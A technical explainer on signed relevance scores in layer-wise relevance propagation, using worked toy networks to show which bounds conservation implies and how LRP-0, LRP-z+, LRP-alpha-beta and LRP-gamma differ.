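# Signed relevance in layer-wise relevance propagation: what conservation guarantees and which bounds fail

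## How layer-wise relevance propagation assigns positive and negative scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains one output of a neural network. It takes the network's output for a given input, such as an image classifier's score for "cat", and divides it among the parts of the input, such as the pixels. Each part gets a score, called its relevance, and the relevances add up to the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, PLOS ONE, 2015) introduced the method. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page by Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute that co-developed LRP, lists later extensions to recurrent networks, one-class support vector machines and k-means clustering.

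Bach and colleagues read a positive relevance score as evidence that the thing the classifier is trained to detect is present, and a negative score as evidence against it. In one of their first tests, they trained a classifier (a kernel machine, not a neural network) on images of simple shapes, labeling an image positive if it contained a polygon and negative if it contained only circles or no shapes. In the heatmap of a test image, pixels near polygons had positive scores, pixels near circles had weakly negative scores, and the empty background had scores close to zero. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) also read word scores as evidence for or against a class.

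If relevances are all zero or positive and add up to a fixed total, none can be larger than that total. LRP can also assign negative relevances, so a single relevance can be many times as large as the total even when the sum is conserved. This can happen in a network with only two inputs and two hidden neurons.

### The forward pass

A neural network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron holds a number, its activation, and passes it on to neurons in the next layer along connections, each of which has a weight. Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ for the weight of its connection to neuron j. The product

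zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ

is the contribution of i to j. Neuron j adds up all the contributions that reach it, plus a constant of its own, the bias bⱼ:

zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The neuron then applies an activation function to zⱼ. The most common one, and the one that matters here, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is active if its sum is positive. Since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, a contribution from a hidden neuron is negative only if the weight is negative.

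The following network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 1. It has no biases, and the output neuron has no ReLU.

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) = ReLU(3 − 2) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) = ReLU(−1 + 3) = 2

f = 4h₁ − 1.5h₂ = 4 − 3 = 1

So the output is 1, the difference between a contribution of 4 from h₁ and a contribution of −3 from h₂.

### The backward pass

LRP starts at the output and works back to the input, one layer at a time. The output neuron's relevance is the output itself. (Some authors start from 1 instead, as *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) mentions; in the example the two conventions coincide.) Every neuron then splits its relevance among the neurons that feed it. Write sᵢⱼ for the propagation share, the fraction of neuron j's relevance that goes to i. A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the neurons it feeds:

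Rᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ · Rⱼ

What remains is to choose the shares, and different choices give different LRP rules. The basic rule, which the later literature calls LRP-0, makes them proportional to the contributions:

sᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / zⱼ

The bias counts as a contribution, and its share is bⱼ/zⱼ. A neuron's shares, including the bias's, sum to 1 because zⱼ is defined as the sum of the contributions. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the next layer, so it has no relevance to split.

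In the example, the contributions to f are 4 and −3, which sum to 1. The shares are therefore also 4 and −3, and the hidden relevances are 4 for h₁ and −3 for h₂.

Now for the inputs. The contributions to h₁ are 3 and −2, with sum 1, so its shares are 3 and −2. Its relevance of 4 splits into 12 for x₁ and −8 for x₂. The contributions to h₂ are −1 and 3, with sum 2, so its shares are −0.5 and 1.5. Its relevance of −3 splits into 1.5 for x₁ and −4.5 for x₂. Adding up what each input gets:

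R(x₁) = 12 + 1.5 = 13.5

R(x₂) = −8 − 4.5 = −12.5

The two scores sum to 1, as they should. They are also both more than twelve times the size of the output they explain.

### Why the total survives

The equality of the totals, layer by layer, is the property that Bach and colleagues call conservation. Its proof takes one line. Add up the relevances of a layer, put in the definition, and change the order of the two sums:

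Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · (Σᵢ sᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ Rⱼ

The last step requires only that the shares of each neuron j sum to 1, so it holds even when shares are negative or larger than 1 and when relevances have any sign. Repeating the argument from the output to the input shows that the relevances of each layer, bias terms included, add up to f.

The same calculation can be written in matrix form. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, collect a layer's shares in a matrix with one column for each upper neuron, and define a rule as conserving if every column sums to 1. For the example's first layer, the columns are (3, −2) and (−0.5, 1.5), and multiplying the matrix by the hidden relevances (4, −3) gives (13.5, −12.5). A whole backward pass is then a product of such matrices, much as the chain rule gives a product of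 matrices of derivatives. Binder and colleagues note that the matrix is not a stochastic matrix, the kind that describes probabilities, because its entries can be negative. Facts about probabilities therefore don't automatically carry over, even though the columns sum to 1.

The proof doesn't require neat layers either. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) treats relevance as a flow on any network without loops, including networks whose connections skip layers. It shows that if as much relevance leaves each hidden neuron as enters it, the input relevances, counting biases as inputs, sum to the output. This holds for flows of either sign.

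Scores can satisfy conservation and still not make sense, as Bach and colleagues illustrate with a deliberately bad rule that makes the shares proportional to the absolute values of the contributions. In the example, h₁ would get 4/7 and h₂ would get 3/7. The total is still 1, but h₂ has a positive score although it lowers the output by 3. Under this rule, every input to a linear classifier gets the sign of the prediction, which Bach and colleagues consider unrealistic for many classification problems. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so the signs depend on the choice of rule, and LRP-0 takes them from the contributions.

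### Where the signs come from

A negative score under LRP-0 can arise in two ways. An input can contribute negatively to a neuron with positive relevance, as x₂ does to h₁ through its weight of −2. An input can also receive negative relevance through a positive contribution. For example, x₂ raises h₂, which lowers the output. Because h₂ has a relevance of −3, x₂ gets −4.5 through it.

When an input's contribution to a neuron and that neuron's relevance are both negative, the input receives positive relevance through that neuron. Here, x₁ contributes negatively to h₂, and h₂ has negative relevance, so x₁ receives +1.5. This makes sense because x₁ reduces the activation of h₂, which would otherwise lower the output further.

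The bookkeeping is easiest with whole paths from an input to the output.

| Path | Weights along the path | Relevance of the path |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → f | 3, 4 | 12 |
| x₂ → h₁ → f | −2, 4 | −8 |
| x₁ → h₂ → f | −1, −1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ → h₂ → f | 3, −1.5 | −4.5 |

For a positive input, a path has positive relevance if it contains an even number of negative weights and negative relevance if it contains an odd number. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) use such paths, which they call walks, as the basic unit and define a neuron's relevance as the sum of the relevances of all walks through it. In the table, for example, the relevances of the two paths through h₂ sum to −3, and those of the two paths that start at x₁ sum to 13.5. In their framework, the relevances of all walks sum to 1, as probabilities do, but individual walks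 can have negative relevance, so relevance is a normalized signed measure.

Bach and colleagues note that, under the proportional rule, the relevance a neuron passes down changes sign wherever a contribution has the opposite sign to the sum of all contributions. For an active ReLU neuron, that sum (bias included) is positive, so each share, which is the contribution divided by the sum, has the same sign as the contribution. If the output neuron's sum is negative, all its shares flip sign, but its relevance is also negative, so the two flips cancel and each neuron in the last hidden layer gets exactly its own contribution to f. A positive score therefore always means that the neuron raises f, even when f is negative.

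### LRP-0 as gradient times input

Each path relevance in the table is the input (here 1) times the weights along the path. The activations in between have dropped out, and this holds for ReLU networks in general. Take a path from input i through neurons j and k to the output. Its relevance is the product of the shares along it, times f:

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · (aₖwₖ / f) · f

where wₖ is the weight from k to the output. For an active ReLU neuron the activation equals the sum, so aⱼ cancels zⱼ and aₖ cancels zₖ. The two f's cancel as well. What is left is aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · wⱼₖ · wₖ. If some neuron on the path is inactive, its activation is zero and the whole product vanishes.

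The gradient of f with respect to an input measures how fast f changes as that input changes. By the chain rule it is also a sum over paths, where each path counts the product of its weights and of the slopes of the activation functions along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. So the same paths survive with the same products of weights, and

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

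In the example, both hidden neurons are active, so f = 13.5x₁ − 12.5x₂ near the given input. The gradient there is (13.5, −12.5), and because both inputs are 1, the relevances are also 13.5 and −12.5.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gave an early proof by this cancellation, provided the denominators include the biases. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general version. For any activation function, LRP with a negligible stabilizer in the denominator equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a neuron's activation to its sum replaces the slope. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are equal. The sigmoid function outputs 0.5 when its sum is 0, so the ratio can become extremely large near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found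 that LRP then failed to give meaningful scores. Gibaru and Nyiri also report that LRP-0 does not equal gradient times input on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be positive or negative.

Because of this equivalence, LRP-0 scores jump wherever the gradient does. When x₂ in the example rises from 1 to 1.5, the sum at h₁ falls to exactly zero. The relevances are close to 13.5 and −18.75 just below that point, and close to 1.5 and −6.75 just above it, where h₁ is inactive. Both pairs add up to the output, which is about −5.25 on either side, so a conservation check would not reveal the jump. Gibaru and Nyiri measured the sensitivity of the whole map on VGG-16, another image classifier. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06 to 0.11% for the other rules they tested.

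### What a negative score says about removing a feature

In a ReLU network, away from such jumps, a negative LRP-0 score measures exactly how much the output falls for a small proportional increase in a feature, with everything else held fixed. For example, x₂ has a score of −12.5, so the output falls by 0.125 if x₂ grows by 1%.

People usually want to know the effect of a large change, such as removing a feature. A common test is to set the feature to zero, run the network again and compare the outputs. Without x₂, h₁ rises to 3, h₂ drops to 0, and the output is 12. Removing this negatively scored feature raises the output by 11, compared with the 12.5 predicted from its score. Without x₁, the output is −4.5, a fall of 5.5, compared with a predicted fall of 13.5. The predictions are off because a hidden neuron switches off as the input shrinks. When x₁ falls to 2/3, for example, h₁ becomes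 inactive, and after that the output falls at a rate of only 1.5 instead of 13.5. If both inputs go to zero together, the output changes by exactly 1, the sum of the two scores, because this network has no biases.

Here at least the signs were right. They need not be. Take a second network, again with both inputs at 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) = 1

f = 3h₁ − 2h₂ = 1

LRP-0 gives x₁ a relevance of 2 and x₂ a relevance of −1. The negative score reflects that a slight increase in x₂ at the given input would lower f. But removing x₂ also lowers f, from 1 to 0, because both hidden neurons become inactive.

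No better rule of this type would fix the problem in general. Ancona and colleagues compared LRP with three related gradient-based methods and with single-feature removal, and proved that the scores match the effect of removal for every subset of features only if the model behaves linearly. Their intuition is that one number per feature is not enough to describe how features interact.

The evidence on how often the sign misleads in practice is mixed. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of features from several networks' inputs and correlated the change in output with the sum of those features' scores. On the simpler models, the correlation came close to 1 for at least some set sizes, and on a handwritten digit, blanking the pixels with the lowest scores raised the output. Both results suggest that negative evidence is real and that such methods can find it. On Inception V3, a much larger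 image classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting the sign.

Users also disagree about how to treat negative scores. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) notes that their influence "is not well analysed" and tries three treatments: keeping them and ranking them below every positive score, setting them to zero, and taking their absolute values. In the first network, all three rank x₂ below x₁, by a wide margin under the first two and narrowly under the third, even though removing x₂ changes the output twice as much as removing x₁.

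## The bounds that hold for non-negative scores and the examples that break them

Conservation suggests that relevance is like a fixed amount of water flowing backward through the network. Gibaru and Nyiri write that relevance is "neither created nor destroyed" inside the network, only redistributed. An amount of water can't be negative, and if the same were true of relevance scores, conservation would guarantee more than a constant total. No score could exceed the total, no group of scores within a layer could sum to more than the total, and if the total were zero, every score would be zero.

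None of this follows for a quantity that can be negative. Relevance is more like a bank balance, which can be overdrawn. Balances of $13.50 and −$12.50 add up to $1, just as the scores of x₁ and x₂, 13.5 and −12.5, add up to 1 in the first example network above. There, h₁ has a relevance of 4 and passes 12 to x₁ and −8 to x₂. Conservation allows any amount of positive relevance to appear, as long as an equal amount of negative relevance appears with it.

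### Three premises

The water argument rests on three premises:

- The propagation shares of each neuron, including the share of its bias, sum to 1.
- No share is negative.
- The output f is zero or positive.

The proof of conservation uses only the first of these. The other conclusions need more:

| Conclusion | Premises that its proof uses |
|---|---|
| The scores add up to f | Shares sum to 1 |
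| No score is larger than f in absolute value | Shares sum to 1 and are non-negative |
| No score is negative | Shares are non-negative, f ≥ 0 |
| Every score lies between 0 and f | All three |
| A subset never receives more than a set containing it | Shares are non-negative, f ≥ 0 |
| If f = 0, every score is 0 | Shares stay bounded, which follows if they sum to 1 and are non-negative |

A single output neuron with two inputs illustrates the effect of each premise. With shares of 1.2 and 0.3, which don't sum to 1, an output of 1 gives the first input a score of 1.2, more than the output. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and an output of −1, the scores are −0.6 and −0.4, so the first input's score is greater than the total of −1. This second failure is harmless, because all the bounds hold with the inequalities reversed when the output is negative. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that non-negative shares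 give every score the sign of the output.

LRP-0 does not guarantee the premise that shares are non-negative. Its shares are all non-negative only if no contribution to a neuron has the opposite sign to the neuron's sum, which is rare in a network with negative weights.

### Every score lies between 0 and f

If all three premises hold, then 0 ≤ Rᵢ ≤ f for every neuron i in every layer.

For the lower limit, start at the output, whose relevance is f and therefore not negative. A neuron in the layer below receives a sum of products sᵢⱼRⱼ. Both factors are non-negative, so the sum is too, and the same argument works for each layer down to the input. For the upper limit, subtract all the other scores from the total:

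Rᵢ = f − Σₖ≠ᵢ Rₖ ≤ f

Here k indexes the other neurons in the layer and any bias terms. The inequality holds because none of the subtracted scores is negative.

In the example, f is 1, x₁ receives 13.5 and x₂ receives −12.5, so both limits fail. Both failures come from the negative score, because conservation makes the score of x₁ equal to 1 − (−12.5), which is above f. Under a conserving rule with a positive output, any score above f means there is negative relevance elsewhere, even if a heatmap shows only the positive part.

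Looser bounds such as 10f or 100f also fail. If the weight from h₂ to the output changes from −1.5 to −1.99, the output falls to 0.02 while the scores become 13.99 and −13.97, so the score of x₁ is about 700 times the output. Bach and colleagues listed this as a drawback of the proportional rule. When a neuron's sum is small, the relevance values it passes down can be arbitrarily large relative to its own relevance.

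A conservation check won't detect any of this. When Gibaru and Nyiri applied LRP-0 to VGG-16 on 200 photographs, the scores, including those assigned to biases, summed to the output to within about one part in a million, even though about half of the relevance in the pixel maps was negative.

### A subset never receives more than a set containing it

People often add up the scores of many pixels to get the relevance of a region. Write R(A) for the sum of the scores in a set A. If no score is negative and B contains A, then R(A) ≤ R(B), whether or not the scores add up to f. This is because R(B) equals R(A) plus the relevance of whatever is in B but not in A, which can't be negative.

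In the example, {x₁} receives a relevance of 13.5 and {x₁, x₂} receives only 1. The empty set has a relevance of 0, which is more than {x₂} receives.

The bound makes it natural to talk about a region's share of the evidence. Gibaru and Nyiri divided 200 photographs of cats and dogs into head, body and background, and split VGG-16's output among them using LRP-z+, a rule with non-negative shares. In the median photograph, the head received 42% of the output, the body 22%, the background 18% and the biases 17%. Because the shares are non-negative, the whole animal must receive at least as much as its head. With a signed rule, the shares would still add up to the output, but the head could receive 300% and the whole animal 50%. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the sums then lose their probabilistic meaning.

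Signed scores also change the search for the most relevant region. When all scores are non-negative, no region is more relevant than the whole image, so the search needs a size limit. Without that limit, the most relevant region under signed scores is the set of all pixels with positive scores, and its relevance can be far above f. In the example, this set is {x₁}.

### A zero output gives zero scores

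If non-negative scores add up to f = 0, they are all zero, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is. This is the special case f = 0 of the first bound.

To break it, change the weight of h₂ in the example to −2. The output is then 4·1 − 2·2 = 0. LRP-0 breaks down here, because the output neuron has a relevance of 0 to split and its shares would be 4/0 and −4/0, so each hidden neuron's relevance takes the form 0/0. Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 wherever LRP-0 gives an answer in this kind of network, still works. Near the given input,

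f = 4(3x₁ − 2x₂) − 2(−x₁ + 3x₂) = 14x₁ − 14x₂

so the scores are 14 and −14. They are also the limits of the LRP-0 scores as the weight approaches −2, as one can guess from the 13.99 and −13.97 above.

LRP-0 fails here because its shares grow without limit as f shrinks, which exactly offsets the shrinking relevance. Negative shares alone don't cause this failure. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also has negative shares, since it sends 2 times a neuron's relevance to its positive contributions and −1 times that relevance to its negative ones. At the output, these shares are the same for every value of f, so when f is 0, the hidden neurons receive zero relevance and every input gets a score of zero.

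An all-zero map would not obviously be better here. This network's output is zero only because the two inputs cancel. Without x₁ the output is −6, and without x₂ it is 12, so both inputs matter a great deal.

### LRP-z+ restores the bounds

The simplest way to avoid negative shares is to ignore negative contributions when splitting relevance. LRP-z+ does this. Write z⁺ᵢⱼ for the contribution zᵢⱼ if it is positive and for zero otherwise. The shares are

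sᵢⱼ = z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ

They are non-negative and sum to 1 as long as the neuron has at least one positive contribution.

In the original example, the contributions to the output are 4 and −3. Only the first is positive, so h₁ receives all of the output's relevance of 1 and h₂ receives nothing. The contributions to h₁ are 3 and −2, so x₁ receives all of h₁'s relevance. The scores are then 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, both between 0 and f, and {x₁} no longer has more relevance than {x₁, x₂}. If the weight of h₂ is −2, f is 0 and so are both scores.

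For an example of researchers arranging a whole network so that these premises hold, see Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues (2019), in *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers*. Their classifier sorts sentences from medical abstracts into five types, such as "method" and "result", and combines information from grammatically linked words. They wanted to show, for each layer, what percentage of the relevance each word carried. To do this, they:

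- used LRP-z+ in the hidden layers, which rules out negative shares
- trained the network without biases, so that all the relevance ends up on words
- set any negative weights in the last layer to zero after each training step, so that the output could not be negative
- moved the ReLU ahead of the step that combines neighboring words, so that this step never received negative activations.

Word vectors contain negative numbers, so the input layer needed a separate rule. With this setup, a word given 20% accounts for a fifth of the total. The example network's signed map, by contrast, would give percentages of 1,350% and −1,250%.

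Schwarzenberg and colleagues also tested their scores by deleting links between words. The classifier's performance fell much faster when they deleted the most relevant links first than when they deleted the least relevant first, so non-negative scores can identify what matters to a network. But they note that LRP can also expose negative evidence and suggest that future versions should use it. In the example, LRP-z+ gives x₂ a score of 0, as it would an unconnected input, although removing x₂ raises the output from 1 to 12.

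### Neither conservation nor the bounds make a map meaningful

Bach and colleagues warned in the original LRP paper that a conserving map is neither unique nor guaranteed to be a meaningful explanation. Their counterexample is the absolute-value rule described above, which gives every input the sign of the prediction. For a linear classifier that adds up one term cᵢ for each of its V inputs, plus a bias b, the score of input i is

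Rᵢ = f · |cᵢ| / Σₖ |cₖ|

If all the terms are zero, so that f = b, each input gets b/V instead.

The rule's shares are non-negative, so it satisfies all three bounds when the output is positive. Applied to both layers of the example network, it gives x₁ a score of 0.45 and x₂ a score of 0.55, which sum to 1. x₂ gets the higher score even though a small increase in x₂ lowers the output.

For the linear classifier, Bach and colleagues prefer the scores b/V + cᵢ, which have the same sign as each term cᵢ if there is no bias. For the example's output neuron, whose terms are 4 and −3, these scores are 4 and −3. Their preferred scores break the first bound, while the scores they reject satisfy it, so the bounds can't be used to judge the quality of the scores.

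They also suggest that if a neuron has positive relevance and a positive sum, the larger of two positive contributions to it should receive at least as much relevance as the smaller. This constraint would rule out some arbitrary maps, but not the absolute-value rule, which differs from LRP-0 mainly in its treatment of negative contributions.

### Why deep Taylor decomposition requires positivity

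The opposite view, that an explanation should have no negative scores, comes from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), which shares several authors with the original paper. The 2015 paper calls a heatmap "conservative" if its scores add up to f, "positive" if no score is negative, and "consistent" if it has both properties. It uses consistency as its formal standard for whether a method is correct.

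Their reason is that they assume f is never negative and measures how much of some object is in the image, or how probable it is that the object is there. An output of zero then means that there is no object, so they argue that the heatmap should be empty rather than contain equal amounts of positive and negative relevance. Consistency guarantees an empty heatmap in this case, by the third bound.

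Bach and colleagues' classifiers instead give positive outputs if the object is present and negative outputs if it is absent, so zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. Strong evidence both for and against the object can produce a zero output, and scores of 14 and −14 describe that situation well. So whether the third bound is desirable depends on what a zero output means. The example network can produce negative outputs (−4.5 without x₁), so it doesn't satisfy Montavon and colleagues' assumption unless one adds a ReLU at the end.

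Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that positivity also assumes the model is free of contradictory evidence. If a classifier looks for polygons and treats circles as evidence against them, a positive heatmap cannot show that the circles lower the classifier's score.

Deep Taylor decomposition derives LRP rules that are consistent. An ordinary Taylor decomposition compares the input with a nearby "root point" where f is zero, and scores each pixel by its change from the root point multiplied by the slope of f there. For a smooth function and the nearest root, these products are never negative, but they generally don't add up to f, because the slope changes between the root point and the input. Finding a root point for a whole network is also slow. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the decomposition to one neuron at a time.

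The neuron h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) in the example shows how this leads to LRP-z+. Its activation and its relevance under LRP-z+ are both 1. With x₂ held fixed because its weight is negative, reducing x₁ from 1 to 2/3 brings h₁ to zero. Multiplying the change of 1/3 by the slope of 3 gives x₁ the entire relevance of 1, and x₂ gets none because it didn't change.

In general, one reduces all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction t until the neuron's output reaches zero. Input i then accounts for t·z⁺ᵢⱼ of the neuron's relevance Rⱼ. These amounts must add up to Rⱼ, so t = Rⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ. Input i therefore receives the fraction z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ of Rⱼ, which is the LRP-z+ rule.

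The derivation needs non-negative inputs, so that positive weights give non-negative contributions. It also needs biases that are zero or negative, so that a neuron is off once all its positive contributions are removed. A root must therefore lie between the original input and the point where those contributions are gone. Under these conditions, Montavon and colleagues prove that the rule is consistent for a network that sums the activations of one layer of ReLU neurons. For deeper networks, they observe that the whole map is consistent if the decomposition at every neuron is consistent.

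Pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, so the input layer may need another rule. If pixel i lies between lᵢ and hᵢ, with lᵢ ≤ 0 ≤ hᵢ, the rule for images makes the shares proportional to (xᵢ − lᵢ)wᵢⱼ for positive weights and (xᵢ − hᵢ)wᵢⱼ for negative ones, neither of which can be negative. The rule for unbounded inputs makes the shares proportional to the squared weights.

In a test on a network that detects a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9, both of these input rules gave positive maps that added up to the output, as the theory predicts. Ordinary Taylor decomposition gave mostly positive scores but lost a large part of the total. Scores based on squared gradients were positive but had no reason to add up to the output, so positivity doesn't imply conservation, and the converse doesn't hold either.

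Conservation and non-negativity together, which Montavon and colleagues call consistency, still allow very different maps. They give two deliberately silly examples that are both consistent, one that divides f equally among all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. In the example network, the first-pixel map is (1, 0), the same map LRP-z+ gives. Squared weights at the input would instead split h₁'s relevance 9 to 4, so x₂ would get about 0.31, a positive score for an input that lowers h₁. Montavon and colleagues conclude that listing every property a meaningful heatmap should have is impossible in practice. They justify a rule by its derivation and treat consistency as a minimum requirement.

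### What survives negative scores

Statements that use only addition also hold for signed relevance. Xiong and colleagues, who scale the total to 1, list several with the same form as the laws of probability. The relevance of a set is 1 minus the relevance of the rest of the layer, as in the example, where 13.5 = 1 − (−12.5). The relevance of the union of two sets is the sum of their relevances minus the relevance of their overlap.

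But inequalities that usually go with these laws can fail. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The corresponding bound for relevance fails for the sets {x₁, x₂}, with relevance 1, and {x₂}, with relevance −12.5. Their union is {x₁, x₂}, so its relevance of 1 is greater than the sum, 1 − 12.5 = −11.5.

Xiong and colleagues also carry over the multiplication law, by which the relevance of two neurons together equals the relevance of one times the conditional relevance of the other. It needs some care when a neuron has zero relevance. The conditional relevance would then require division by zero, and Xiong and colleagues set it to 0. For probabilities, this is harmless, because an event with probability 0 has no part with a positive probability. But consider this variant of the second example network, with both inputs at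 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) = 1

f = 4h₁ − 2h₂ = 2

The path from x₂ through h₁ has relevance 4 and the path through h₂ has relevance −4, so x₂ has zero relevance. The multiplication law would therefore give each path zero relevance.

Gibaru and Nyiri ran into a similar problem with relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities, it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets are the same. They wanted to characterize each LRP rule as the flow with the lowest relative entropy to a reference. For a neuron with shares of 2 and −1, putting absolute values into the formula gives −log 3 for a split into 2/3 and 1/3, which is lower than the 0 it gives for the correct split. To fix this, they had to rescale the absolute values to sum to 1 and separately exclude splits with the wrong signs.

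Some bounds do survive. The largest of n scores that add up to f is at least f/n, since otherwise the sum would be too small. And the absolute mass, the sum of the absolute values of the scores in a layer, bias terms included, is always at least as large as the output:

Σᵢ |Rᵢ| ≥ |Σᵢ Rᵢ| = |f|

The inequality holds because scores of opposite signs cancel in the right-hand sum but not in the left-hand one. The two sides are equal only if no two scores have opposite signs, as with LRP-z+. In the example, the output is 1, and the absolute mass under LRP-0 is 7 in the hidden layer and 26 at the input.

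The absolute mass M also gives a correct replacement for the bound on subsets. Let P be the sum of the positive scores and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Then P − N = f and P + N = M, so

P = (M + f)/2 and N = (M − f)/2

A set's relevance is at most P and at least −N. In the example, these limits are 13.5 and −12.5, and {x₁} and {x₂} reach them. If no score is negative, M equals f, and the limits are again f and 0.

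## How absolute relevance grows from layer to layer

Under a conserving rule, no set of neurons in a layer can have more relevance than (M + f)/2 or less than −(M − f)/2, where M is the layer's absolute mass and f is the network's output. These limits are useful only if M is also limited, but M can change from layer to layer even though f stays the same. Under LRP-0, M grows from 1 to 7 to 26 in the first example network.

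### What one layer can do to the mass

Taking absolute values in the definition of relevance gives

Σᵢ |Rᵢ| = Σᵢ |Σⱼ sᵢⱼRⱼ| ≤ Σⱼ |Rⱼ| · (Σᵢ |sᵢⱼ|)

because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The bracket on the right adds up the absolute values of neuron j's shares. Call it the neuron's amplification factor.

If no share is negative, the factor is the sum of the shares, which is 1, so the mass of the lower layer is at most that of the upper layer. Since the mass also can't fall below |f|, a pass that starts from f and uses only non-negative shares has a mass of exactly |f| in every layer.

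A negative share pushes the factor above 1, because the positive shares must then sum to more than 1. In the example, the output neuron has shares of 4 and −3, so its factor is 7. The factor is 5 for h₁, with shares of 3 and −2, and 2 for h₂, with shares of −0.5 and 1.5. The hidden relevances are 4 and −3, so the mass at the input can be at most 4·5 + 3·2 = 26, and the actual mass equals this bound.

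For LRP-0, the factor depends on how closely a neuron's positive and negative contributions cancel. Let p be the sum of the positive contributions and q the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The factor is (p + q)/|p − q|. Contributions of 4 and −3 give a factor of 7, while contributions of 4 and −3.98 give 399.

### The mass can also shrink

The inequality above is strict whenever a neuron receives relevances of opposite signs. In the previous section's network with f = 4h₁ − 2h₂ = 2, x₂ receives +4 through h₁ and −4 through h₂, which cancel. The mass rises from 2 at the output to 6 in the hidden layer, where the relevances are 4 and −2. It falls back to 2 at the input, where x₁ has relevance 2 and x₂ has 0.

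The final map, (2, 0), looks like one from a rule with non-negative shares and doesn't show that the hidden layer contained evidence against the output. x₂ has zero relevance in this map but still affects the output, which drops from 2 to 0 without it. A small mass at the input can mean either that there was little conflicting evidence or that there was a lot and it canceled. Distinguishing these cases requires the masses of the layers in between.

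### Two rules that limit negative shares

LRP-z+ keeps the total absolute relevance constant by leaving out negative contributions. Two other rules allow some negative relevance but limit how much of it a neuron can create.

LRP-αβ, which Bach and colleagues introduced along with LRP itself, splits relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. Write z⁻ᵢⱼ for a contribution if it is negative and 0 otherwise, the counterpart of z⁺ᵢⱼ in LRP-z+. The shares are

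sᵢⱼ = α · z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ − β · z⁻ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁻ₖⱼ

with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. Both fractions are non-negative and sum to 1 over the inputs, so the shares sum to α − β = 1, provided the neuron has contributions of both signs. Setting β = 0 gives LRP-z+.

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) says the α-β rule was meant to prevent the "blow-up of relevances" that LRP-0 can cause and to let users decide how much weight negative relevance gets. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that α = 2 and β = 1 produce sharp, nice-looking heatmaps, which is a judgment about appearance. That paper and *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) use α − β = 1, but the innsight paper and Gibaru and Nyiri require α + β = 1, so the same rule has β = −1 there. The sign convention therefore needs checking before a setting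 is copied.

LRP-γ instead multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ, with γ ≥ 0, and then splits relevance in proportion, as LRP-0 does:

sᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γz⁺ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γz⁺ₖⱼ)

This rule equals LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches LRP-z+ as γ grows. Binder and colleagues note that researchers have recently used it to faithfully explain transformers and Mamba, another architecture for sequences such as text.

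In the first example network, the contributions to f are 4 and −3. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 gives h₁ a relevance of 2 and h₂ a relevance of −1, whatever the sizes of the two contributions. Then x₁ receives 2·2 = 4 through h₁ and (−1)·(−1) = 1 through h₂, for a total of 5. x₂ receives −2 through each, for a total of −4.

LRP-γ with γ = 1 doubles each positive contribution. At the output, the contributions 4 and −3 become 8 and −3, with shares of 1.6 and −0.6. At h₁, 3 and −2 become 6 and −2, with shares of 1.5 and −0.5. At h₂, −1 and 3 become −1 and 6, with shares of −0.2 and 1.2. x₁ therefore receives 1.6·1.5 + 0.6·0.2 = 2.52, and x₂ receives −1.6·0.5 − 0.6·1.2 = −1.52.

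| Rule | h₁, h₂ | x₁, x₂ | Mass at output, hidden layer and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −3 | 13.5, −12.5 | 1, 7, 26 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 2, −1 | 5, −4 | 1, 3, 9 |
| LRP-γ (γ = 1) | 1.6, −0.6 | 2.52, −1.52 | 1, 2.2, 4.04 |
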